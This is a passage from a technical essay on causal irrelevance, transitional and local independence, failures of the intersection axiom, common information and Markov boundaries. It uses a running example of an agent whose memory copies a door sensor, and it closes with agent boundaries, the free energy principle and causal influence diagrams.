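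The weak axiom avoids the error because its second premise, X ↛ Y | W, is false for this lamp. The lamp is also a counterexample to weak union on the target side, which would derive X ↛ Y | W from X ↛ (Y,W). An agent could easily make these mistakes. If it tried the button a few times with the power off, saw that nothing changed, and dropped the button from its model of the lamp, it would never find the plan of switching on the power and then pressing the button.

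The lamp also contradicts Galles and Pearl's conclusion that the deterministic version obeys all the path axioms except transitivity. Directed paths obey ordinary right decomposition, since anything that blocks every path to Y and W blocks every path to Y, but the lamp violates it. Bonet credits the 1997 paper with proofs of strong union, left decomposition and both intersection axioms. He takes weak right decomposition from Pearl's book *Causality* (2000) and proves it himself, since nobody had published a proof.

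Both forms of intersection hold, although intersection fails for probability. The proof of the left form takes two steps (leaving out the variables that stay the same throughout):

Y(x, w) = Y(x′, w) = Y(x′, w′)

The first premise allows the change from x to x′ while W stays at w, and the second allows the change from w to w′ while X stays at x′. In a probability distribution, the intermediate combination (x′, w) may never occur. For example, the agent's sensor and memory always agree, which is why intersection fails for them as evidence about the action. An intervention can make them disagree. With the sensor fixed at 0, writing a 1 into the memory changes the action, so the memory is causally relevant given the sensor, and a premise of left intersection is false.

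Strong union and intersection together yield composition. If X ↛ Y | Z and X ↛ W | Z, strong union adds W to the fixed variables in the first statement and Y to those in the second, and right intersection then gives X ↛ (Y,W) | Z. Contraction follows in the same way, as do the source-side versions. Causal irrelevance therefore obeys both intersection and composition, which probabilistic independence does not always satisfy.

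The proof of intersection depends on being able to set every variable separately, which is impossible when two variables describe the same thing. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas while holding every particle's energy fixed, so the middle term in the proof may not exist. An agent that reasons about influence at several levels of description therefore can't assume that intersection holds between them.

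Bonet adds three axioms. Weak transitivity derives X ↛ Y | Z,W from X ↛ (Y,W) | Z if W ↛ Y | Z,X also holds. This is target-side weak union with the missing premise added. Linearity applies when fixing either U or V would stop X from influencing Y. In its simplest form, if U and V do not influence each other while X is fixed, then X does not influence Y even when U and V are both free to vary. Context substitution lets a reasoner replace one target with another under certain conditions.

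All these axioms are sound for every model with unique solutions, including some with feedback loops, but Bonet leaves open whether they are complete for that class. He proves completeness for two smaller classes. In a strongly recursive model, the graph of all influences has no loops. A recursive model only needs to have no loops within each state of the background, so one robot could follow another on some days and be followed by it on others. For each class, he adds a rule of inference that accepts a statement if it holds in every consistent completion of the premises that fits the class. A program can check this because there are finitely many completions. Bonet concedes that the rule is rather complex, and which ordinary axioms could replace it is also an open question.

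The calculus can also detect loops. One of Bonet's examples could describe an agent with a two-line notebook page. A sensor's reading goes on the first line, the agent copies it onto the second, and the second line controls a motor. The sensor influences the motor, but fixing either the page or the agent stops this influence. The page and the agent influence each other, and Bonet proves that no recursive model has the same pattern of relevance. Treating the two lines as separate variables removes the loop, because the signal then passes along a chain. Whether an agent is in a loop with part of its world can therefore depend on how finely the agent describes that part.

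In Bonet's models, X can influence Y only if some directed path from X to Y avoids the fixed variables. *Agent Incentives* likewise uses the fact that if an acyclic graph has no such path, X does not influence Y in any compatible model. A path does not guarantee influence, as the dimmer example shows.

### Actions without probabilities

Causal irrelevance requires a complete set of mechanisms, but an agent may know much less. It might know only how likely each outcome is under each available action. It may also have no probabilities for the actions themselves, since it has yet to choose. Constantinou and Dawid (2015) developed a relation for such cases in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, and Forré (2021) proposed a stronger one in *Transitional Conditional Independence*.

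With finitely many outcomes, Forré's definition says that X ⊥ Y | Z when there is a single table of probabilities Q such that

P(x, y, z | t) = Q(x | z) · P(y, z | t)

for every input t, where an input could be an action. Z alone has to account for X, by the same rule whatever the agent does. Y may depend on the action. X is now the target and stands on the left.

Suppose the agent can turn a dial that sets the probability of a heater coming on, while someone in another room tosses a fair coin. The coin is independent of the heater because heads has probability 1/2 at every position of the dial, but the heater is not independent of the coin because no single probability of its coming on is right for every position. Symmetry fails even though the heater and the coin are independent in the ordinary sense at any one position. The dial is not independent of the coin either. Forré shows that a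 variable the agent chooses is independent of anything given Z only if Z determines that variable.

Forré explains why two simpler approaches fail. The first puts a probability distribution on the actions, which turns a claim about every action into a claim about a mixture of them. If the agent is certain what it will do, the mixture contains only one action, which caused the problem with the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills. The second approach checks ordinary independence for each action separately. The action is constant within each check, and a constant is independent of everything, so none of these checks can detect that the action matters.

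Without symmetry, transitional conditional independence still obeys decomposition, weak union and contraction on both sides, though weak union on the target side needs a technical condition, which is met whenever all the variables are discrete. Constantinou and Dawid also found that this axiom holds for their own relation under conditions like discreteness, but left the general case open. The restriction matters because a proof that one can read independences off a graph with inputs uses the axiom at every step. Symmetry holds, under a similar condition, if Z includes the action or if there is no action to choose. Composition and intersection do not hold in general, just as in ordinary probability.

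This asymmetry is compatible with symmetric information. Given a symmetric relation that obeys the usual axioms, we can define a new one by always adding the input T to the source side, so "X is independent of Y given Z" means X ⊥ (Y,T) | Z in the original relation. Swapping X and Y gives a different statement, Y ⊥ (X,T) | Z. Forré proves that the new relation always satisfies the asymmetric axioms. Applying the construction to d-separation gives a rule for graphs in which some nodes are inputs. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) connects these relations to the causal calculus for continuous variables.

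One could force symmetry by counting X and Y as independent whenever either direction holds. The heater and the coin would then be independent, even though the heater depends on the dial. Worse, the symmetric relation could no longer test whether a reading S screens X off from the action. Forré's relation has independence from the action built in, so he can write this claim as X ⊥ T | S or simply as X ⊥ nothing | S. The reverse of the second form, nothing ⊥ X | S, is always true, so under the symmetric relation every reading would satisfy the second form, however uninformative it was.

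### Influence over time

An acyclic graph of an agent that keeps acting and observing needs a new copy of every variable for each moment. Local independence, which Schweder introduced in 1970, needs only one node for each process. In Didelez's (2012) informal version, from *Asymmetric Separation for Local Independence Graphs*, process A is irrelevant to process B given C when

present of B ⊥ past of A | past of (B,C)

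This means that if you know the histories of B and C, also knowing the history of A doesn't help you predict B's next change. The definition assumes that the order of events in time is known. Theories based on factored sets are meant to recover that order from the independences.

One of Didelez's examples is a loop of three processes, which could be an agent's actions, the world and a sensor: action → world → sensor → action. Given the sensor's history, the world's past is irrelevant to the next action because it affects the action only through the sensor, but past actions are still relevant to the world. Didelez's graph rule, δ-separation, captures this asymmetry by deleting the arrows out of the target process before looking for open paths. *Graphical models for marked point processes based on local independence* (2007) explains that those arrows lead to the target's future, whereas the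 question is about its present.

Didelez proves weak union on both sides for local independence, and decomposition and contraction on the source side. Intersection holds on the target side, but on the source side it requires that any events recorded by both of two groups of processes come from processes the groups share. This condition rules out treating an exact copy, such as the agent's memory of its sensor, as a separate process.

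Decomposition can fail on the target side. Suppose a door affects both a sensor and the temperature of a room. Someone who knows the histories of the door and the temperature learns nothing about their next changes from the sensor. But someone who predicts only the temperature, and knows only its history, can learn from the sensor whether the door has been open. Dropping the door from the targets also removed its history from the background knowledge. Similarly, dropping the power from the targets in the lamp example made it one of the variables that someone could set.

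Mogensen and Hansen (2018), in *Markov equivalence of marginalized local independence graphs*, avoid the problem by allowing the sets to overlap, so each statement specifies whether the target's own history is known. *Faithful graphical representations of local independence* (2023) proves decomposition on both sides for a definition of this kind. The choice of convention matters for an agent that forgets its past actions. Suppose its actions affect a meter, and some unobserved process affects both the meter and a thermometer. If the agent remembers its actions and the meter readings, the thermometer's past readings don't improve its prediction of its next action. If it remembers only the meter readings, the thermometer's past readings help it infer its past actions, and so predict its next one. *Weak equivalence of local independence graphs* (2023) has an example with this structure.

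Mogensen and Hansen mainly wanted to account for unobserved processes. An agent smaller than its world always leaves some processes out, and Mogensen and Hansen's graphs can represent those that remain. Didelez gives an example of what can go wrong when a process is left out. Nurses visit elderly people, the visits reduce hospital stays, and a hospital stay leads to more visits. Health affects hospital stays and survival, and by assumption the visits have no other effect on survival. If health isn't measured, survival can still appear to depend on the visits, because a hospital stay after a visit is different evidence about a person's health than a stay without one.

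The relations in this table obey different axioms. Each entry lists the sides on which the axiom holds in general. The last column uses Didelez's convention.

| Axiom | Causal irrelevance | Transitional independence | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | source | both | source |
| Weak union | source | both | both |
| Contraction | both | both | source |
| Intersection | both | neither | target; source on a condition |

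### Symmetry in the loop between agent and world

In the loop of action, world and sensor, treating influence as symmetric would lead the agent to one of two errors. The world's past is irrelevant to the next action given the sensor, so symmetry would make past actions irrelevant to the world, and the agent would conclude that its actions have no effect. If the agent instead started from the fact that its actions affect the world, symmetry would imply that the world affects its actions by some route other than the sensor, and the agent would believe in a channel it doesn't have.

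The same thing happens if causal irrelevance is treated as symmetric. Since the door influences the memory, the memory would also influence the door. An agent that wanted the door open could then try to open it by writing a 1 into its memory.

Information should be treated as symmetric even if causal influence is not. The physical process runs from the door to the sensor, but the agent has to reason from the reading back to the door. Suppose it treats the reading as relevant to the door but the door as irrelevant to the reading. It gives an open door a probability of 50%, rising to 90% after a reading of 1, and gives a reading of 1 a probability of 50%. The probability that the door is open and the reading is 1 is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. But if the door is irrelevant to the reading, the same probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A trader could sell the agent a one-dollar ticket on that event for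 45 cents and buy it back for 25. Epistemic irrelevance can be one-sided without this contradiction only when some beliefs are imprecise or some probabilities are zero.

An agent in a loop therefore needs a symmetric relation for learning and a directed one for acting. Forré's construction derives the directed relation from the symmetric one by adding the agent's choice to the source side. But the derived relation covers only the choices that the model treats as inputs. If writing to the memory is one of them, the agent can express that the door does not depend on it. Otherwise, the agent knows only that the door and the memory are correlated, and it needs a model of the mechanisms to tell which one influences the other.

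## When does intersection fail?

The agent with the door sensor violates intersection simply by having a good memory. Because the memory M is an exact copy of the sensor's reading S, each adds nothing about the door W for someone who knows the other:

- door ⊥ sensor | memory
- door ⊥ memory | sensor

Intersection would then make the door independent of the sensor and the memory together. But the chain rule gives

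I(W; S,M) = I(W; S) + I(W; M | S) = 0.53 + 0 = 0.53 bits

so an agent that relied on this axiom would throw away all its evidence about the door.

Both premises are true only because the sensor and the memory never disagree. An intervention could make them disagree, so causal irrelevance doesn't have this problem.

An agent with ranked probabilities has beliefs about what it would mean for its sensor and memory to disagree. If it would trust the sensor over the memory, then the sensor matters even given the memory, so the first premise is false and the example no longer violates intersection. But *Independence for full conditional measures, graphoids and bayesian networks* evaluates several definitions of independence for such beliefs and shows that intersection may still fail.

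### What two variables have in common

The example generalises. Suppose we can compute some quantity B from Y alone and also from Z alone, and X depends on Y and Z only through B. Once we know Y, we know B, so learning Z gives no further information about X. The same is true with Y and Z exchanged, so both premises of intersection hold. *Algebraic Aspects of Conditional Independence and Graphical Models* (Kahle, Rauh and Sullivant, 2017) shows the converse, that such a B exists whenever both premises hold. If X depends on B, the conclusion of intersection is false.

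The usual safeguard is strict positivity, which requires every combination of values to have positive probability. The two premises then say that

P(x | y) = P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

for all y and z. The left side doesn't depend on z and the right side doesn't depend on y, so all three are constant, and X is independent of Y and Z together.

Strict positivity is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. *Ignorable Common Information, Null Sets and Basu's First Theorem* (San Martín, Mouchart and Rolin, 2005) quotes a complaint that the assumption rules out Bayesian networks with functional constraints, tables in which some entries must be zero, and physical systems with forbidden states.

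To find out what the proof does need, draw a dot for each possible value of Y and each possible value of Z, and join y to z if the two can occur together. (The dots are values here, not variables as in a causal graph.) The equation above holds along every line, so moving from one end of a line to the other never changes the probabilities for X. They are therefore the same throughout any connected component of the graph. Let C be the component that contains the actual values of Y and Z. Either variable by itself is enough to work out C, and we have shown:

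if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Z | Y, then X ⊥ (Y,Z) | C

Information theorists call this the double Markov property. Doubrovinski (2026) gives the line-by-line proof in an appendix to *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*. If the graph is connected, C has only one possible value and carries no information, so X ⊥ (Y,Z) and intersection holds.

C contains everything that Y and Z have in common, in the strict sense that any quantity we can compute from Y alone and also from Z alone is a function of C. The entropy of C, which is its uncertainty in bits, is the Gács–Körner common information of Y and Z, which Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) describes it as the rate at which one can extract the same randomness from both sources.

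Common information can be much smaller than mutual information. The sensor and the memory have one bit of each, but the door and the sensor have 0.53 bits of mutual information and no common information. This is because all four combinations of door and reading are possible, which makes the graph connected. As *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems (2015)* explains, even highly correlated variables have no common information unless they can be written as (U,Q) and (V,Q), with the same part Q in both.

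The double Markov property also tells us how badly intersection fails. Since Y and Z determine C, the chain rule gives

I(X; Y,Z) = I(X; C) + I(X; Y,Z | C) = I(X; C)

whenever the two premises hold. Intersection claims that this is zero, so its error is the number of bits that C gives about X. For the door, C is the reading, and the error is the full 0.53 bits.

A connected graph can have many missing lines. San Martín and colleagues give a table with five values of one variable and four of the other in which half of the twenty combinations are impossible, yet the two variables have no common information. As another example, suppose two dials have ten positions each. If they always agree, the graph has ten components. If they can differ by one position, however rarely, the graph is connected and intersection holds, though near-copies cause other problems.

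### Failures with and without functional dependence

If X, Y and Z each have two values, there are not many ways to fail. Write p₀₁₁ for the probability that X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 1, and so on. Boege computes that every violation has one of two patterns of zeros:

- p₀₀₁ = p₀₁₀ = p₁₀₁ = p₁₁₀ = 0, so Z always equals Y.
- p₀₀₀ = p₀₁₁ = p₁₀₀ = p₁₁₁ = 0, so Z is always the opposite of Y.

The other four probabilities can take almost any values that sum to one. The door, the sensor and the memory fit the first pattern, with probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45.

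Fink (2009), in *The binomial ideal of the intersection axiom for conditional probabilities*, proved the corresponding result for any number of values, which Dustin Cartwright and Alexander Engström had conjectured. The distributions that satisfy the premises form families, one for each way to divide the values of Y and the values of Z into the same number of blocks and pair the blocks off. Within a family, Y and Z always fall in paired blocks, and X depends only on which pair it is. Intersection holds throughout the family with a single pair, and every other family contains violations. When Y and Z have two values each, there are three families, two of which are Boege's patterns. There are 25 families when they have three values each, and 339 when they have four.

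Intersection can still hold for a particular X when the graph has more than one component. In Boege's example, X and Y are independent fair coins and Z is the opposite of Y. Y and Z share one bit, but that bit is independent of X, so the conclusion of intersection is true. A broken sensor that reads 0 or 1 at random would be similar, since the memory would share its readings and neither would carry any information about the door. The graph has to be connected only if intersection is to hold for every possible X, because with two or more components, taking C as X gives a violation.

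Boege also proves three new sufficient conditions for a particular X, Y and Z. Each requires a fourth variable G with one of these pairs of properties:

- X ⊥ G and Y ⊥ Z | G
- Y ⊥ G and X ⊥ Z | G
- Z ⊥ G and X ⊥ Y | G

He derives them from conditional Ingleton inequalities, which constrain the entropies of four variables. The component C explains the conditions more directly, because each one makes X independent of C. In the first, X is independent of G, and Y and Z are independent given G. Since C is a function of Y and also a function of Z, it is independent of itself given G, which means that G determines C. X is therefore independent of C. In the second, C is independent of G because it is a function of Y, and independent of X given G because it is a function of Z. Contraction then makes C independent of X. The third condition is the second with Y and Z exchanged. The broken sensor meets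 the first condition if we take the memory as G.

In all the violations so far, one variable determines another. Boege remarks that violations without any functional dependence exist but need more values. Suppose the agent keeps two logs of its sensor. Both record whether the reading was "open" or "closed". The first also notes whether it was day or night, but only when the reading was "open", and the second notes whether the room was warm or cold, but only when it was "closed". The time of day and the temperature have nothing to do with the door. These combinations are possible:

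| First log | Second log: closed, warm | Second log: closed, cold | Second log: open |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | yes | yes | no |
| open, day | no | no | yes |
| open, night | no | no | yes |

Neither log determines the other, since "closed" in the first leaves the temperature unknown and "open" in the second leaves the time unknown. The door and the logs don't determine each other either. But the graph has two components, one for each reading. Given either log, the other adds no information about the door, yet together they give 0.53 bits about it. San Martín and colleagues use the same pattern of zeros in an abstract example. Each log needs at least three values, because if one had only two, each of the two components would contain just one of them, and the other log would determine which it was.

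Noise in a continuous quantity doesn't always prevent failure either. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) gives an example in which A lies either between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B is A plus an error of at most 0.3. X is 0 if B is negative and 10 if B is positive, plus some noise of its own. B could be a robot's measurement of its position A beside a wall. The measurement is almost never exact, but it always puts the robot on the correct side of the wall. The side is therefore common information, and X depends on A and B only through it, so A and B are each irrelevant to X given the other. Peters points out that the same distribution could come from A → B → X or from X ← A → B.

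He also proves that, for continuous densities, intersection holds for every X if and only if all the separate regions of possible (A,B) pairs can be linked through regions that share a value of A or a value of B. The robot's two regions share neither, so intersection fails for some X.

### A condition found several times

The earliest example of the problem that San Martín and colleagues describe is a faulty theorem that Debabrata Basu published in 1955. It states that if a statistic V is independent of a sufficient summary T of the data for every value of an unknown parameter θ, then V carries no information about θ. The theorem applies intersection, with V in the role of X. The proof mishandled events of probability zero, and in 1958 Basu published a corrected theorem with an extra condition.

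The condition excludes cases such as two exact measurements of θ, T and V. Given θ, both are constants and therefore independent. T is sufficient because it determines θ. But V also determines θ, so it carries all the information about θ.

Gács and Körner arrived at common information through a different problem in 1973, and Dawid proved the double Markov property in a general form in 1980. San Martín and colleagues then showed what the absence of common information means in the two settings that statisticians use most. For finite tables, it means that no reordering of rows and columns splits the table into separate blocks. For jointly normal variables, it means that learning Z does not reduce the rank of Y's covariance matrix, so Z doesn't exactly determine any varying combination of Y's components. Fink reached the condition through algebra, and Peters through the search for causal graphs.

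### Why the axioms hide copies

Statements of intersection usually require Y and Z to be disjoint sets of variables. This requirement is necessary because if Y and Z were the same variable, both premises would hold automatically, as Y adds no information once Y is known. Intersection would then imply that every variable is irrelevant to every other. The requirement does not exclude an exact copy such as the memory, because a copy counts as a separate variable.

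Van der Gaag and Meyer argue in *Informational Independence*, a Utrecht University report, that looking only at disjoint sets hides functional dependences. They also consider statements of the form X ⊥ X | Z, which mean that learning X tells someone who knows Z nothing new, so Z determines X. They propose an additional axiom, determination, by which X ⊥ X | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z for every Y. In the sensor example, memory ⊥ memory | sensor and sensor ⊥ sensor | memory are both true, so the two premises of intersection follow by determination.

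Independence statements between disjoint sets can't express that one variable determines another. The door, the sensor and the memory satisfy the same such statements as the door and the two logs, even though the sensor determines the memory and neither log determines the other. These statements also can't distinguish an action that the agent is certain to take from one that it picks with a private coin toss and that affects nothing else in the model. Both are independent of every other variable. They differ only in the statement action ⊥ action, which holds only for the certain action.

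For strictly positive distributions, van der Gaag and Meyer add an axiom that forbids all functional dependences. They also mistakenly extend intersection to overlapping sets. By the argument in which Y and Z are the same variable, the extended axiom makes every variable independent of itself, which their new axiom rules out.

### Records, actions and summaries

Common information is normal for an agent inside its world. A digital memory usually stores an exact copy of the sensor's output, and some systems carry a description of themselves. Doubrovinski analyses John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which reads a tape that describes the machine, builds a new machine from that description and copies the tape. The tape determines the machine, so the two have information in common. Doubrovinski proves in an abstract model that an undisturbed run can look the same whether the new machine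 was built from the tape or copied from the old machine. Distinguishing the two cases requires changing the old machine and checking whether the change appears in the new one.

The agent's actions also share information with whatever it computes them from. This can mislead an agent that uses its records to learn the effects of its actions. San Martín and colleagues discuss a corresponding inference about treatments and unobserved traits of patients. Suppose a robot opens its shutters whenever its light sensor reads "bright", and the power from its solar panel depends on the light but not on the shutters. Given the position of the shutters, the reading is irrelevant to the power, because the reading can be inferred from their position. If the shutters were also irrelevant given the reading, intersection would imply that the power is independent of both. But in the records, the power is higher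 when the shutters are open. An agent that trusted intersection would therefore conclude that the shutters matter even given the reading, and might open them on a dark day to get more power.

A noisy sensor does not guarantee that intersection holds. The axiom allows for background knowledge, so the graph has to be connected for every possible state of that knowledge. The door and the sensor pass this test until the model includes the sensor's error bit N. Given N, the door's state determines the reading and the reading determines the door's state. Each is then irrelevant to the agent's action once the other is known, although together they determine the action. A more detailed model of the noise can therefore introduce failures that a cruder model didn't have.

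Intersection can fail when we include both a system's details and a good coarse-grained description of them. Suppose a thermometer measures the gas from the earlier example. Someone who knows the energies of all the particles can't predict the thermometer's reading any better by also learning the gas's temperature. Temperature is a useful concept because someone who knows it gains almost nothing by learning the energies as well. If they gained exactly nothing, intersection would imply that the thermometer is independent of the gas, even though it measures the gas. Intersection fails in the same way when a statistician lists a sufficient summary next to the data it came from. It can hold between a summary and its details only if the summary omits something relevant, or if neither was relevant to begin with.

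## What does a model of an agent lose without intersection?

An agent with an exact memory violates intersection. The main argument for keeping the axiom anyway is that it guarantees each agent a single smallest set of variables it must watch in order to ignore all the others. Some theorists also use that set to define the agent's boundary.

### The smallest set worth watching

A Markov blanket of a variable T is a set of other variables that makes T independent of everything else in the model. Someone who knows the values of the variables in the blanket can ignore the rest when predicting T. By weak union, adding variables to a blanket always gives another blanket, so only the small ones are interesting. A Markov boundary is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it.

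Pearl and Paz showed in 1985 that intersection makes the Markov boundary unique. Suppose T had two boundaries, B₁ and B₂. Let C be the variables they share, Y the rest of B₁, Z the rest of B₂, and R the variables in neither.

1. Since both are blankets, T ⊥ (Z,R) | C,Y and T ⊥ (Y,R) | C,Z.
2. Decomposition drops R from each: T ⊥ Z | C,Y and T ⊥ Y | C,Z.
3. Intersection combines these: T ⊥ (Y,Z) | C.
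4. Weak union, applied to the first statement in step 1, gives T ⊥ R | C,Y,Z.
5. Contraction joins steps 3 and 4: T ⊥ (Y,Z,R) | C.

So C is a blanket by itself, and it lies inside both B₁ and B₂. Neither boundary contains a smaller blanket, so both must equal C.

This is useful to an agent with limited time. It can start from everything it observes and discard variables one by one, as long as the remainder is still a blanket. If intersection holds, it ends up with the same set whatever order it discards them in. The same proof works for a node's parents in a graph if we apply it only to the variables earlier in the ordering. Pearl and colleagues note that for a strictly positive distribution, the ordering therefore determines the whole network.

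In the running example, the sensor S, the memory M and the action A always agree. Given the sensor's reading, the other two are constants, so {S} is a blanket of the door W. The empty set is not a blanket, because the reading is evidence about the door. The same argument works for {M} and {A}, so the door has three disjoint Markov boundaries. If an agent discarded variables one by one, the order would determine which of the three it kept.

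Any of the three is enough to predict the door, but two of them identify the wrong part if the agent wants to know where the door affects it. The choice of parents is ambiguous in the same way. In the order door, sensor, memory, action, the smallest parent set of the action can be {M} or {S}. The first gives the chain from the earlier sections, and the second gives a graph with arrows from the sensor to both the memory and the action. Both graphs fit the probabilities perfectly, but in the second, writing a 1 into the memory doesn't change the action.

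Biologists have the same problem with molecular signatures, sets of gene measurements that predict a trait such as a disease. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* proves that the signatures that predict as well as possible with no redundant genes are exactly the Markov boundaries of the trait. If intersection fails, a trait may have several such signatures, and *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* (Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues, 2013) presents methods that look for all of them.

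Finding all the Markov boundaries of a variable doesn't tell us how much each other variable contributes to it. *Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) proposes three criteria for a measure of how much one variable contributes causally to another, and proves that no measure can meet all three when there are several Markov boundaries. An agent that tried to work out how much of its behaviour was due to its sensor and how much to its memory would face this problem if it knew only the probabilities.

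### Three ways to read a missing line

Intersection also matters for undirected graphs, in which plain lines join the variables. The absence of a line can mean three things:

- Pairwise Markov property: two variables with no line between them are independent given all the others.
- Local Markov property: each variable is independent of its non-neighbours given its neighbours.
- Global Markov property: if every path from X to Y passes through Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z.

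The global Markov property implies the local one, which implies the pairwise one. Boege notes that the classic use of intersection in the theory of graphical models is to give the reverse implications. With intersection, a modeller can check the variables two at a time and still trust what the graph shows about large groups.

In the running example, any two of the four variables are independent given the other two, because the other two always include a copy of the reading. A graph with no lines therefore has the pairwise property. Someone who assumed that the graph also had the local or global property would conclude that the agent has no connection to the door.

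Without intersection, the local property also fails to guarantee the global one. For example, five variables could form a row: a sensor, its exact memory, an alarm, a second exact memory and that memory's own sensor. The two sensors are independent, and the alarm sounds exactly when both memories contain a 1. Each variable is a function of its immediate neighbours, so it is independent of the rest given those neighbours, and the row has the local property. The global property would also make the two memories independent given the alarm. They are not, because if the alarm is silent and the first memory contains a 1, the second must contain a 0. Pearl and colleagues make the same point about sequences in time. In a Markov chain, where each step depends only on the one before, each step is also independent of everything else given its two neighbours. They note that the converse requires intersection.

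Geiger and Pearl (1990), in *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Independence and Their Application to Bayesian Networks*, give an example in which someone samples five-letter words from an unknown language and finds two independences. The first two letters are independent of the last two given the third, and the third is independent of the first and fifth given the second and fourth. If we draw a line between every pair of letters and delete those between letters that either finding makes independent, the remaining four lines join the letters in a row. If every word has positive probability, intersection holds and this graph shows exactly the independences that follow from the two findings, so each letter depends on the earlier ones only through the letter just before it. Without intersection, that doesn't follow. Suppose the first, third and fourth letters always match but vary from word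 to word, while the other two never vary. Both findings are still true, but the third letter depends on the first and not on the second.

### Where the agent ends

The best-known account that uses conditional independence to describe an agent's boundary is neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. It divides a system into internal states, external states and a Markov blanket between them, which consists of sensory and active states. The internal and external states are independent given the blanket.

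Friston usually describes the system by smooth dynamics with random fluctuations, which settle into a steady distribution. His derivations take the logarithm of this distribution's density, so the density must be positive, and intersection therefore holds. The internal states, once chosen, then have a unique Markov boundary. But assuming positive density excludes the difficult case of an exact digital memory.

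*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) raises a different problem by showing that works on the principle define Markov blankets in ways that are not equivalent. One can define a blanket by which states directly drive which others, or by conditional independence in the steady distribution. A blanket under one definition may not be a blanket under the other, even if all probabilities are positive. Suppose the door never moves, the sensor takes a fresh reading every minute that is right 90% of the time, and the memory holds the previous reading. If the current reading is "open", the door is open with a probability of 90%. If the memory also contains "open", the probability is 98.8%, and if it contains "closed", 50%. So the door and the memory are not independent given the current reading, even though the door affects the memory only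 through the sensor.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of the critics' observations are correct but none undermines the principle. They focus mainly on solenoidal coupling, a circulating part of the dynamics that leaves the steady distribution unchanged.

Other defenders have relaxed the definition. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds to the objection that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It cites work on systems with many dimensions, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1. That work allows "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and measures the leakage with an index that is zero for a strict blanket. But soft blankets bring back the problem of copies. If the memory miscopies one reading in a million, intersection rules it out as a strict blanket of the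 door, but the memory and the sensor are both still excellent soft blankets.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), by Jelle Bruineberg and co-authors, raises a more basic objection, which doesn't depend on positivity. It distinguishes Pearl's blankets, which are features of a model and help with inference, from Friston's, which are supposed to be real borders in the world. It argues that the mathematics of the first kind doesn't by itself establish the second. The example of the agent with the sensor supports this argument. Even if the agent's memory is slightly noisy and the door has a unique boundary, {S}, a modeller who omits the sensor from the variables will find the boundary at the memory.

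Andrew Critch's 2022 posts define boundaries as directed Markov blankets, which take time into account. At each moment, the world consists of an interior, an environment, and a boundary. The boundary has a passive part that takes things in and an active part that acts on the environment. A perfect boundary meets two conditions. The current environment gives no further information about the next state of the interior and the active part once the current interior and boundary are known. The current interior likewise gives no further information about the next state of the environment and the passive part once the current environment and boundary are known. Critch measures leaks by conditional mutual information, which is also defined for deterministic systems, so he doesn't need positivity.

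This handles the sensor that takes a reading every minute, since the memory's next content depends only on the current reading. Delays also help with copies, because a memory one step behind its sensor doesn't always match it, but they don't help when two copies exist at the same moment. Suppose the sensor sends its reading along two wires, and the memory is connected only to the first. There are no leaks if we take the first wire as the passive boundary and the second as part of the environment, or the other way round, because both wires carry the same signal. The definition therefore accepts both boundaries, although only the first wire would affect the agent if it were cut.

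### Why no graph fits

Researchers in AI safety often model agents with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with extra nodes for the agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity it tries to increase. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. *Agent Incentives* applies d-separation to such a diagram to determine whether an agent could gain by observing another variable.

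Suppose the agent with the door sensor sees only its memory when it chooses an action, and its utility depends on the action and the door. Could it gain by looking at the sensor as well? The path from the sensor through the door to the utility is active given the memory, so the diagram allows for a gain. But if the memory is an exact copy, there is nothing to gain. The diagram's verdict covers every model with those arrows, including models with unreliable memories, and it can't express that this memory is perfect. (It doesn't err in the other direction. If d-separation rules out a gain, there is none.)

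*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses related graphs to decide which parts of a system are agents. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Testing this means changing how parts of the system work and seeing which other parts adjust. An experimenter who can do that can also change the memory without changing the sensor, and so can find the arrows even when one is an exact copy of the other. But the limits of d-separation return when someone reads independences off the finished graph.

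These limits arise because d-separation always satisfies intersection. If intersection's conclusion were false, some path from X to Y or Z would be active given W. Starting from X, this path has a first node that belongs to Y or Z. If that node is in Y, the part of the path before it contains nothing from Z, so conditioning on Z as well as W doesn't block it. There is then an active path from X to Y given Z and W, which contradicts the first premise. If the node is in Z, the second premise is contradicted in the same way.

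Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that for some sets of variables, no graph has exactly the right d-separations. Take a vector X of n numbers, its mean Y, and a noisy effect of the mean, Z = Y + N, where the noise N is independent of X. An example would be a robot that averages several thermometers and sets a heater by the average, with some error. Three facts hold:

- X ⊥ Z | Y, because the individual numbers add nothing about the effect once the mean is known.
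- Y ⊥ Z | X, because the vector determines the mean.
- Z is not independent of X and Y together.

A graph whose d-separations matched the independences exactly would have to separate Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X. Since d-separation satisfies intersection, the graph would also separate Z from X and Y together, which contradicts the third fact. This contradiction can arise even when only one variable determines the other. Here the vector determines its mean, but the mean doesn't determine the vector, since many vectors have the same mean.

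A distribution is faithful to a graph if its independences are exactly the separations in the graph. Most methods for learning causal graphs from data assume faithfulness. Sadeghi and Soo's *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) points out that one generally can't test faithfulness to an unknown causal graph, and proposes weaker assumptions, most of which are testable. Some methods need only adjacency faithfulness, which requires variables joined by an arrow to be dependent whatever else is known. But the sensor and the memory violate even this assumption, since they are independent given the action. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations among the frequent sources of such violations, along with influences that cancel and variables that matter only in combination.

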